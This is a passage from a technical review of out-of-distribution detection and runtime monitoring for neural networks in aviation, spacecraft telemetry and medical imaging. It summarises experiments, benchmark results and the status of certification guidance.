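Abstaining suits a retinal model that can refer a photograph to a clinician, but *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a car on a highway cannot pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar. The car can discard one frame and rely briefly on its last estimate of the road, but that estimate soon becomes outdated.

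Asking a person takes time. In the braking example, suppose the detector needs one second to raise an alarm and the driver needs two more to understand the situation. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 83 of the 100 metres before the driver brakes. People may also stop taking alarms seriously if only one in 1,000 is correct.

A simpler controller can respond faster. Ferreira and colleagues describe the neural simplex architecture, in which a high-performance neural controller hands over to a simpler, safe one when the monitor detects unsafe behaviour. This is difficult for vision, because a controller without a neural network may have no way to find the road or a pedestrian. A backup camera can replace a broken one, but fog would obscure its view too. The handover must also happen while the simpler controller can still cope, for instance while the car still has room to stop.

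Stopping is often the default for robots and cars, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, though it can break off a landing if the alarm comes early enough. A vehicle can also respond in stages, slowing down after weak evidence and stopping only after stronger evidence. This makes a false alarm less disruptive but delays the full response to a true one.

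Some responses to an alarm try to recover a usable answer. Software can remove haze from an image, or the system can look again with a higher-resolution sensor. A network that cannot distinguish a car from a truck could report "vehicle", which may be enough to avoid a collision. These repairs work only if the system has identified the problem correctly, since removing haze will not help a network label a disease that it never learned.

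The threshold should also depend on how much harm the response itself does. If acting on a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as asking a person, the system should ask whenever the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 1%. If the only response is an emergency stop, and acting on a wrong answer is five times as bad as stopping, the system should stop only when that chance exceeds 20%. An OOD score does not directly give the chance of a wrong answer, so developers have to estimate it from labelled tests, and the estimate may be badly wrong for unforeseen inputs.

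Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to an alarm before deployment, including who assesses the alarm and how the team corrects its cause. Engineers can store rejected inputs, label them and use them to retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's features and scores, so engineers then need to recalibrate any threshold that relies on them.

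## Unfamiliar inputs in aircraft and spacecraft

Some aircraft systems take only a few numbers as input, so engineers can test every input the system will ever process. This is impossible for systems that use camera images, so engineers have to rely on monitors instead. A 2026 runway experiment shows how many good images those monitors still reject.

### Collision avoidance with every case tested

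ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers precompute tables of scores for every possible instruction in every situation. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and issues the instruction with the highest score. The full tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while recent flight management computers have 512 MB.

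Researchers therefore train neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. But a network that gets an entry wrong might output an instruction for the pilot to turn toward the other aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, study a remedy that needs no OOD detector. They tried it on two simplified, open-source versions of the system, HCAS for left and right turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

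The three inputs to an HCAS network are the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. The original table covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, which makes 53,792 grid points. HCAS has 40 such networks, one for each combination of time to closest approach and previous instruction. VCAS has nine networks with four inputs and 4,053,465 grid points each.

Building and using a Safety Net takes four steps:

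1. Train the network on every grid point.
2. Run the network on every grid point again and compare its answers with the original table.
3. Store each grid point with a wrong answer, along with the correct instruction, in a lookup table.
4. In flight, search the lookup table first and use the network only if the situation is not there.

The network only has to reproduce a finite table and will never receive any other input, so testing it on the training data is correct here, though it would normally be a mistake.

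| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network agrees with the original table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored errors (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit on current hardware and always give the original table's answer at the grid points. A worse network would need a larger lookup table but would not make the system less correct. On an ordinary processor, HCAS took 20 microseconds to give an answer and VCAS took 46, and the system needs to give only one answer per second.

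The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points. The software rounds each situation to the nearest grid point. At long range, the HCAS grid has distances of 40,000, 48,000 and 56,000 feet, so an aircraft 43,000 feet away gets the answer for 40,000. The original system interpolates between the scores of neighbouring points and may choose a different instruction. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net, from 2021, whose developers used formal verification to prove agreement over whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

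A Safety Net also cannot correct a wrong entry in the original table or a wrong reading from a sensor. HCAS is much simpler than the real system. It fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, but the real system must handle speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,000 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-scale version of one HCAS network would have about 1.2 billion grid points, roughly 22,000 times as many as the simplified version.

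Inputs outside the grid are easy to recognise. If the other aircraft flies at 300 feet per second, comparing that speed with the permitted value is enough to raise an alarm.

### Why camera images allow no such test

A Safety Net requires a list of all possible inputs and the correct answer for each, and neither exists for a camera. Even at the small image size used in CIFAR-10, the number of possible images has more than 7,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are meaningless noise, but nobody can list the ones that aren't.

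Listing flight conditions instead of images still leaves too many cases to test. Six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. Ten values for each would give a million views of every runway, and each view changes with the light, the season and the objects on the ground. A person or a simulator would also have to supply the correct answer for each image, whereas the collision-avoidance engineers already had a table of correct answers to check against.

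Developers can therefore test only a sample, and they add monitors for the images that the sample missed.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues tested such monitors on a network that draws a box around the runway. Their operational design domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with painted markings, and an aircraft inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. The cone limits distance, roll, pitch, yaw, descent angle (2.2 to 3.8 degrees) and sideways deviation (4 degrees).

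The team discarded the LARD training images outside the cone, which left 7,868 of 12,212. It split these by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. A random split would have put near-identical views of the same runway in both groups and inflated the validation results.

The monitors work in series:

- The position monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of the cone. It assumes that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply these values.
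- The image monitor checks brightness, saturation, entropy and edge density, and rejects images with values that were extreme in the training set.
- The box monitor works like Outside-the-Box, with boxes drawn around the last-layer values of correct detections in training.

The position and image monitors run before the network, and the box monitor runs after it. Dario and colleagues call only the image monitor an "OOD monitor", because an unusual value inside the network could mean either an unfamiliar image or a poor interpretation of a familiar one.

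The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The team counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box whose overlap with the correct box was less than 70% of the area the two boxes covered together. The network made errors on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the residual hazard and the availability cost as percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from the published values, is the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted.

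| Monitors | Errors accepted | Correct answers refused | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Position and box | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and box | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

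Together, the three monitors stopped 48% of the errors, but they refused 40.8% of all images. Refusing that many at random would have stopped 40.8% of the errors on average. The network had found the runway correctly in most of the refused images, which amounted to 31.1% of all images. It was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three checks.

The box monitor was the most selective. Adding the image monitor to the other two removed another 13.1% of the images, but the error rate among those was about the same as among the images that remained, so on ordinary images the image monitor was hardly better than removing images at random.

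This calculation penalizes the position monitor somewhat unfairly. The monitor is meant to reject images from outside the approach cone, where nobody intends to use the system, but these rejections count against it whenever the network's output happens to be correct.

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other. The three monitors stopped errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of the images when used separately, and on 9.7% when used together. If they had caught errors independently, the combined figure would have been about 10.2%, so they mostly catch different errors. But Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

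If the image monitor's limits cut off the most extreme 1% at each end of the four properties, it should reject at most about 8% of images like those in training, but it rejected 19.1% of the test images. The 22 training runways evidently did not cover the range of brightness, colour and texture at 79 others, although some test images also came from outside the cone.

### What the monitors did with damaged images

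The team then altered the test images with five kinds of damage at three strengths. The position monitor could not detect the damage, because the aircraft's position stayed the same. Fog violates the written ODD, but the dataset had no weather information for the monitor to check. The table shows some of the results for the image monitor alone.

| Images | Errors without a monitor | Images refused | Errors accepted |
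|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% |
| Mild frosted blur | 27.2% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% |

Under mild noise, the monitor accepted none of the network's errors, but it refused 99.8% of all images, including nearly all of the 68% that the network got right. Heavy fog raised the network's error rate by only nine percentage points, yet the monitor again refused almost every image.

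Under medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the network's errors nearly doubled, but the monitor refused about as many images as it did without any damage. The network made errors on 38.6% of images, and the monitor accepted most of these, equal to 32.7% of all images. It probably missed them because this kind of blur moves pixels locally and leaves the overall brightness and colours almost unchanged. Adding the box monitor reduced the accepted errors only to 27.5% of all images, which is still more than the network made on undamaged images with no monitor.

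The four image properties therefore measure how much an image's general appearance has changed, which does not reliably show how much the change harms the network's performance. The box monitor was least useful when the network performed worst. Under heavy noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the box monitor caught only about 6% of those errors, compared with 20% of its errors on undamaged images.

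Dario and colleagues consider a high refusal rate acceptable for damaged images because such damage is rare. This is convincing for heavy noise, where most answers are wrong anyway, but less so for fog, since an aircraft in fog stays in it for much of the approach. Refusing 95% of the images then amounts to switching the system off when the pilots can see least, which is safe only if another landing aid can take over.

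### A consistency check from satellite navigation

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's answer is physically possible. Satellite navigation receivers already make this kind of check using receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can calculate its position from all of them and check whether the measured distances fit that position. If one satellite sends a faulty signal, the distances won't all fit.

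Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, apply the same idea to runway images. Their network predicts where the four corners of the runway lie in the image and gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each coordinate, which is its estimate of how large the error may be. The real positions of the corners are known from airport data.

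Software then searches for the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predicted corners, and calculates where the corners should appear from there. With $r_i$ for the remaining misfit in each of the eight coordinates, the test value is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Eight coordinates went into the fit, and the fit adjusted six numbers, which leaves two independent chances for a disagreement to show. If the network's errors follow the normal distributions it predicted, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. For a chosen threshold $t$, the false-alarm rate is then

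$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

A threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose the misfit is 3 pixels in two of the coordinates and zero in the others, and each standard deviation is 1 pixel. Then $T$ is 18. Normal errors would produce a value this high only about once in 8,000 images, so the system rejects the answer.

Valentin and colleagues trained their network on LARD images, and its average error was 0.8 pixels. In one failure, it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. It located the near end correctly, but no possible aircraft position fitted both locations. When the team introduced an error of the same size into all the validation images, the values of $T$ were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but 184 metres is a large error, and the experiment does not show how small an error the check can detect.

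Some errors do not affect $T$, because a different aircraft position would explain them. Suppose the network outlines a parallel runway of the same length and width instead of the correct one. The four corners would be perfectly consistent with each other, but the calculated position would be wrong by the distance between the runways. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors at the corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. Using more known points, such as runway markings, would give more chances to find a disagreement, but would not help if the parallel runway were identical.

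The check also depends on the predicted standard deviations. If they are too small, it raises too many false alarms, and if they are too large, it misses errors. On the validation images they were slightly too small, and the team suggests increasing them by about 20%. On unfamiliar images they may be badly wrong. A network that reports a large uncertainty for every corner will pass the check easily, and in that case the system should reject the answer because the uncertainty is large.

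Even so, this monitor has an advantage over the other three because it needs no examples of outliers and no estimate of how familiar an image is. If ice on the lens, glare or something nobody has thought of moves one corner and not the others, the geometry no longer fits.

### Telemetry from a satellite and a rover

Spacecraft operators also compare measurements with expectations. A spacecraft sends back thousands of streams of readings, such as temperatures, voltages and motor currents, and engineers need to notice when one is abnormal. They have few examples of past faults, and a new fault may not resemble any of them.

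In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues tested a detector on data from NASA's soil-moisture satellite SMAP and Mars rover Curiosity. They trained a separate network for each of 82 data streams to predict the next reading from recent readings and the commands sent to the spacecraft. The commands matter because a jump in motor current is normal after a command to move but may not be without one.

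The OOD score is the prediction error, smoothed over time, so a high score means unusual behaviour. The threshold adapts to recent errors $e$:

$$\epsilon = \mu(e) + z\,\sigma(e)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the errors and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The software tries several values of $z$ and selects one that separates a few large errors from the rest, which are small.

A further step, called pruning, removes doubtful alarms. The software sorts the peak errors of the suspected anomalies from highest to lowest, adds the highest normal error at the end, and calculates the percentage drop from each value to the next. If the peaks are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.29, and the highest normal error is 0.28, the first drop is 40% and the others are about 3%. With a minimum drop of 13%, the software keeps the alarm at 0.50 and removes the other two.

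Engineers' incident reports supplied 105 known anomalies for the test:

| | Anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 89 of 105 | 93 |
| With pruning | 84 of 105 | 12 |

Pruning removed 81 false alarms but made the detector miss five more real anomalies. This is probably a good trade for a small operations team, since it cut the share of alarms that were false from half to one in eight. With pruning, the detector found 59 of 69 anomalies on the satellite but only 25 of 36 on the rover, whose activities vary much more from day to day.

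The test covered short periods around known anomalies. Anomalies are rarer in routine operation, so a larger share of alarms would be false. The incident reports may also omit faults that nobody noticed. The results do not carry over to a landing aircraft, because engineers on the ground often have hours to investigate an alarm, whereas a pilot may have seconds.

### Categories of data for aviation

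Aviation engineers have developed a vocabulary for the different inputs that monitors for known limits and monitors for unknown problems have to handle. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with a model for use during take-off. The operational design domain (ODD) of the component that contains the model allows speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model itself may be used only from sea level upward, because there are too few data from below sea level.

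| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Corner case | several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | a data error that looks normal | 20,000 feet entered as 2,000 feet |
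| Novelty | inside the written ODD, which lacks a parameter that matters | unusual air temperature |

The same input can belong to different categories for different parts of a system. For example, an input of Mach 0.2 at 500 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but nominal for the component around it. The component therefore has to recognise the input and send it to another function, such as conventional software without a neural network.

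An outlier can also mean that the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and the monitor would raise an alarm on every such flight. If the developers had meant to include these aircraft, they should extend the ODD and collect more data. Engineers therefore need to review rejected inputs as well as block them.

Wrong values that fall within the normal range, called inliers, are harder to detect. If a take-off model receives an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 20,000, the value is ordinary for that model, so no OOD score for it can reveal the error. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the value with an independent source, such as a second altimeter.

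Novelty is the hardest category, and Kaakai and colleagues argue that a monitor may be unable to detect novel inputs. In their example, an aircraft flies at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet. Both values are within the ODD's limits, but the ODD does not include air temperature, and the model gives an output that would suit Mach 0.225. If engineers had known that temperature mattered and could measure it, they would have made it a parameter of the ODD, and the input would no longer be a novelty.

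This argument is sound for monitors that check a list of parameters. It is weaker for detectors that examine whole images or streams of readings, since these can react to something that nobody put on a list. For example, a deer on the runway changes the image, but whether a particular detector reacts to it depends partly on luck and has to be tested. If the detector misses the deer, the system can still limit the damage, for instance by checking that the model's output stays within a plausible range.

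### What regulators ask for

Regulators want evidence that the training data cover the operational design domain (ODD) and that the system can handle conditions outside it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the approaches of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA began with general guidance, the FAA with individual applications.

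In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects developers to define requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data, and to check the data against them. Developers must also test the model on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and give numerical bounds on how well it generalises to new inputs. Christensen and colleagues note that the bounds from statistical learning theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A runway detector cannot avoid this problem, but a Safety Net does, because its error on the grid is zero by construction.

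EASA (2026) also lists questions for other aviation authorities to put to applicants. The questions are whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, how representative the data are, and how the operator will detect drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The list contains no numerical limits, so it does not determine whether monitors that unnecessarily reject 31% of all images would be acceptable.

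According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA describes a trained model by six characteristics. These include data completeness, which means that the data must cover the whole range of valid inputs, and behaviour, which includes what the model does with inputs from outside its ODD. Applicants must write requirements for each characteristic and show that the finished system meets them. In an early case, Collins Aerospace and the FAA agreed on such evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. They chose this function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so an error would do little harm.

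SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, are working on a joint standard that both regulators could recognise, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It is based partly on the categories from Kaakai and colleagues. For inputs outside a model's ODD, they recommend OOD detection, filtering and a switch to an alternative function, but as design options rather than a fixed procedure.

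None of this amounted to a finished set of rules in late 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published on 3 June 2026, comments closed on 12 August |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | published on 10 November 2025 for consultation |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety | strategy from 2024, without detailed certification rules |
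| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft, publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA (2026) announced that proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to systems that operate with no person present. NPA 2025-07 proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply these specifications to individual areas of aviation. In the United States, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts in late September 2026.

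The joint standard is behind schedule. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target and reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives the end of December, with supporting documents and worked examples to follow by mid-2027.

The first edition of the standard will also be limited to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first edition will cover software only up to level C, and EASA likewise excludes levels A and B for now. A vision system that guides an aircraft to the ground, or a network that issues collision-avoidance instructions, would probably be level A or B unless something else in the aircraft could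 catch its errors. The usual target for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours, a rate that no feasible test can demonstrate.

The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to evaluating the finished product. The runway experiment supports this concern. Its developers followed good practice by writing down an ODD, removing the training images that violated it, and keeping the training and test runways apart. But only measurements on the finished system showed that the monitors unnecessarily refused 31% of all images and missed most of the errors caused by medium frosted blur.

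## Unfamiliar inputs in medicine

Hospital staff take most medical images with dedicated equipment and in set positions, so retinal photographs look much alike. A stray chest X-ray among them is easy to recognise, but a disease missing from the training set is much harder because staff photograph it with the same camera and in the same way.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, distinguished images unrelated to the task, images taken or prepared differently from the training images, and images of conditions absent from the training set. One of their models recognised ten conditions in frontal chest X-rays. They tested it first on everyday photographs and X-rays of other body parts, then on chest X-rays taken from the side or of children, and finally on frontal X-rays of four conditions they had left out of training, such as a collapsed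 lung.

Many detectors could detect the unrelated images and those taken differently. Cao and colleagues tuned each detector on one of the four held-back conditions and tested it on the other three. No detector was reliably better than guessing. *DIAGNOSE* (2022) likewise ranks badly taken images as harder to filter out than unrelated ones, because badly taken images may share content with the training images.

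### New scanners and new diseases

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical datasets, grouped into three benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network classifies small crops from stained slides of breast cancer as dividing cells, cells that only look as if they are dividing, or everything else. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors on that benchmark. The first combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, the second uses only the last layer of features, and the third is the maximum softmax probability.

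| Unfamiliar cells | Several layers | Last layer | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cells, different stain | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| Breast cells from a needle sample, different stain | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.830 |
| Same cancer, two other scanners | 0.986 and 0.998 | 0.569 and 0.603 | 0.517 and 0.550 |
| Five sets with a new cancer and other imaging conditions | 0.990 to 0.997 | 0.610 to 0.689 | 0.518 to 0.589 |
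| Two new cancers, same scanner and laboratory | 0.715 and 0.738 | 0.637 and 0.525 | 0.602 and 0.537 |

For the detector that uses several layers, the order of difficulty is the same as in 2020. It recognises a new cancer almost perfectly if the scanner has changed too, but only moderately well if it hasn't. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that it mostly reacts to the scanner. Early layers of a network respond to colours and edges, which change with the equipment, and the last layer retains less of this information. For the last-layer detector, a new scanner is therefore about as hard to recognise as a new cancer, so the order of difficulty depends partly on the detector.

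The near-perfect results also had help, because Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detector on samples of every new cancer in the test. Even so, a threshold that caught 95% of the cells from one of the two cancers in the last row would have rejected 84% of familiar cells. (The paper describes its FPR95 the other way round, but its percentages for this benchmark are multiples of 1/251, and 251 is the number of familiar test images.)

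The surgery benchmark doesn't follow the same order. Its network names the instrument visible in videos of gallbladder operations. The several-layer detector had an AUROC of 0.457, slightly worse than guessing, on frames with moderate smoke, in which the instrument is still clearly visible. With heavy smoke, which hides the instrument, its AUROC was 0.844. That may be the right behaviour, since the network may still name a visible instrument correctly. The last-layer distance had an AUROC of only 0.402 on pictures of polyps inside the bowel, which are much stranger inputs than smoky frames.

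The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.346 on robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The network labelled many of these as graspers, with an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% when it gave that label to familiar frames. It had apparently learned to use "grasper" for instruments that fitted none of its other classes.

In the third benchmark, a network separates brain MRI scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The several-layer detector averaged 0.995 across stroke scans, brain tumour scans and CT scans. The stroke and tumour scans come from other research collections, so differences in how they were acquired may explain some of this success.

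Across the three benchmarks, feature-based detectors did better than logit-based ones, the reverse of the usual result on ImageNet. On the near-OOD sets, the average AUROC was 0.786 for the last-layer Mahalanobis distance, 0.532 for the softmax score and 0.488 for energy. SCALE, which ranked first in Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, reached 0.597, so a hospital evidently can't choose a detector from results on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and belong to fewer classes, so their features form tighter groups, but have not tested this explanation.

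### Images sent to the wrong model

Unrelated images are common enough to need a filter, and the filter can be simple. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical software company VUNO, compares two ways of separating standard colour photographs of the retina from all other images. One measures 39 properties of the image and passes them to 100 decision trees, and the other uses ResNet-18, a small neural network for images.

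Both had an AUROC of 1.000. The trees relied mainly on how round the bright area is, whether all four corners are dark, and how smooth the texture is. Retinal cameras produce a round, reddish picture on a black background, and hardly anything else in a hospital archive looks like that. The same checks would be useless for ordinary photographs, which have no standard shape or colour. An engineer can also see why the trees rejected a picture. This was harder with the ResNet, because maps of the regions that influenced it looked almost the same for a standard retinal photograph and for a different type of retinal photograph that it should reject.

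People can check how the trees reach a decision, which is a better argument for them than the speed the paper emphasises. At the lowest resolution, the trees took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and the ResNet took 183, but 173 of those 183 milliseconds were spent loading the model and the image. A hospital server would normally keep the model in memory, and without the loading step the trees need 16 milliseconds and the network 10.

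The external test is also easier than it appears. It contained 14,637 images that were not standard retinal photographs and only 597 that were, so a program that rejected everything would have been 96% accurate. The test's skin and endoscopy images come from collections that also supplied training images, so it provides little evidence of how the models would handle a type of image that neither was trained on.

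*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) reports 99% accuracy for a filter that screens images before they reach a brain tumour classifier. The filter first rejects colour pictures. It then rejects an image if its features lie far from those of every class, if the top probability is below 80%, or if the probabilities are too spread out. In a test on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, the filter rejected all 50 non-MRI images and wrongly rejected one MRI scan.

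Holiday snapshots pose little practical risk to a brain tumour model. Gupta and Monga call the test preliminary and note that it lacks brain CT, ultrasound and damaged MRI scans, all of which would be harder to detect. It also contains no MRI scans of diseases outside the four classes. The colour check alone scored 97%, which left little room for the more elaborate second stage to improve the result.

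The published figures are also hard to reconcile with the design. The colour check alone wrongly rejected 6% of the MRI scans, but the whole filter rejected only 2%. If every image has to pass the colour check before it reaches the second stage, that stage can only add to the rejections.

### Outlines drawn on the wrong scan

Many medical networks perform segmentation, marking a region instead of naming a disease. Radiotherapy planners use it to outline tumours. A segmentation network's errors can go unnoticed, because a wrong outline looks just as definite as a correct one.

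In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) trained a network to outline lung tumours on CT scans and then gave it scans of patients without lung cancer. It outlined at least one tumour in about 90% of the scans of patients with a blood clot in the lung, and in about two thirds of the scans of kidney cancer patients and of people with a healthy pancreas. Such scans can reach a lung model when the hospital's image archive sends them to the wrong program.

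Their detector, RF-Deep, uses these mistakes. It takes the network's features from the area around each supposed tumour and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. The forest learns from labelled examples of lung cancer scans and unsuitable scans, and 20 of each were enough for good results. The table compares RF-Deep with two detectors that need no unsuitable scans for training.

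| Scans | Softmax: AUROC, FPR95 | Mahalanobis: AUROC, FPR95 | RF-Deep: AUROC, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.886, 38% | 0.873, 45% | 0.958, 15% |
| Chest, negative for COVID-19 | 0.866, 49% | 0.845, 59% | 0.933, 26% |
| Kidney cancer | 0.957, 23% | 0.992, 3% | 1.000, 0.1% |
| Healthy pancreas | 0.946, 34% | 0.992, 3% | 1.000, 0% |

Abdominal scans are easy to detect, but scans of other chest diseases are harder. The forests in the last column were trained on the same type of scan they were tested on, which favours them. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan therefore also averaged the forests and tested them on two types of scan that none had been trained on. The AUROC was 0.947 for patients with COVID-19 and 0.973 for breast cancer, so the method carries over to some new diseases of the chest.

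The detector works less well when the false tumour is small. Among scans with the smallest outlines, it missed 64% of the COVID-19 scans and 69% of the breast cancer scans. The forest apparently has little information to distinguish a small outline from that of a real early tumour. A doctor might also believe the network most easily in these cases.

Finding no tumour can also be a sign that a scan is out-of-distribution, since every patient in the intended group has a tumour. Flagging scans with no detected tumour raised the AUROC for the COVID-negative scans from 0.933 to 0.954, but caused false alarms on nearly 3% of lung cancer scans.

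Segmentation can fail just as badly on the right organ when the scan comes from another hospital. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one site and tested them on scans from five others. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match.

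| Site and equipment | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Training site: surface coil, 3 tesla | 92.8% |
| Internal coil, 1.5 tesla (Hong Kong) | 89.0% |
| No coil, 1.5 to 3 tesla | 86.0% |
| No coil, 3 tesla | 68.2% |
| Internal coil, 1.5 tesla (Boston) | 63.1% |
| Internal coil, 3 tesla | 18.0% |

The Hong Kong and Boston sites used the same type of coil and the same field strength, yet their scores differ by 26 points. A rule based on the equipment listed in the scan's header would treat them alike. A change of patients also lowered the score of networks that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The networks were trained on healthy people, and their score fell from 89.6% to 54.6% on data from elderly people and patients with Alzheimer's disease.

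Joham and colleagues use two detectors to check the network's outline, rather than whether the scan is unfamiliar. The first uses only the outline and measures how far its shape (roundness, flatness, largest diameter) is from the shapes of correct outlines. Like the geometric check on runway corners, it tests whether the answer is plausible and needs no access to the network. It would miss an outline with a normal shape in the wrong place. The second detector draws the outline on the scan and compares DINOv3 features from that area with those of correctly outlined training scans.

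Both detectors sort cases so that experts can correct the worst ones first. To judge the sorting, Joham and colleagues put the $n$ cases in order from least to most suspicious. The error in each case is 1 minus its Dice score. If $a_k$ is the average error of the first $k$ cases, their measure is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n}{n}$$

The AURC is the average error among the cases the clinic accepts, averaged over every possible number of accepted cases. Suppose three outlines have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The perfect order, from lowest error to highest, gives averages of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3, so the AURC is 0.18. If the detector ranks the worst outline as the least suspicious but keeps the other two in order, the AURC is 0.42. The bad sorting raises the AURC by 0.23 (before rounding).

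For the prostate scans, this penalty was 0.028 for the shape detector and 0.030 for the DINOv3 detector when the team sorted each site's cases separately. The best older method, which has to align every new scan with the training scans, had a lower penalty of 0.022, but the differences are within the margin of error.

Earlier studies sorted the cases from all sites into one list. If some hospitals have much worse outlines than others, a detector can then score well by recognising which hospital a scan came from. One detector that used only the general look of the scan scored 0.055 on the combined list and 0.075 within sites, where lower is better. A radiologist at a single hospital would get the within-site result. Joham and colleagues recommend publishing both, since a centre that reviews scans from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospitals are difficult.

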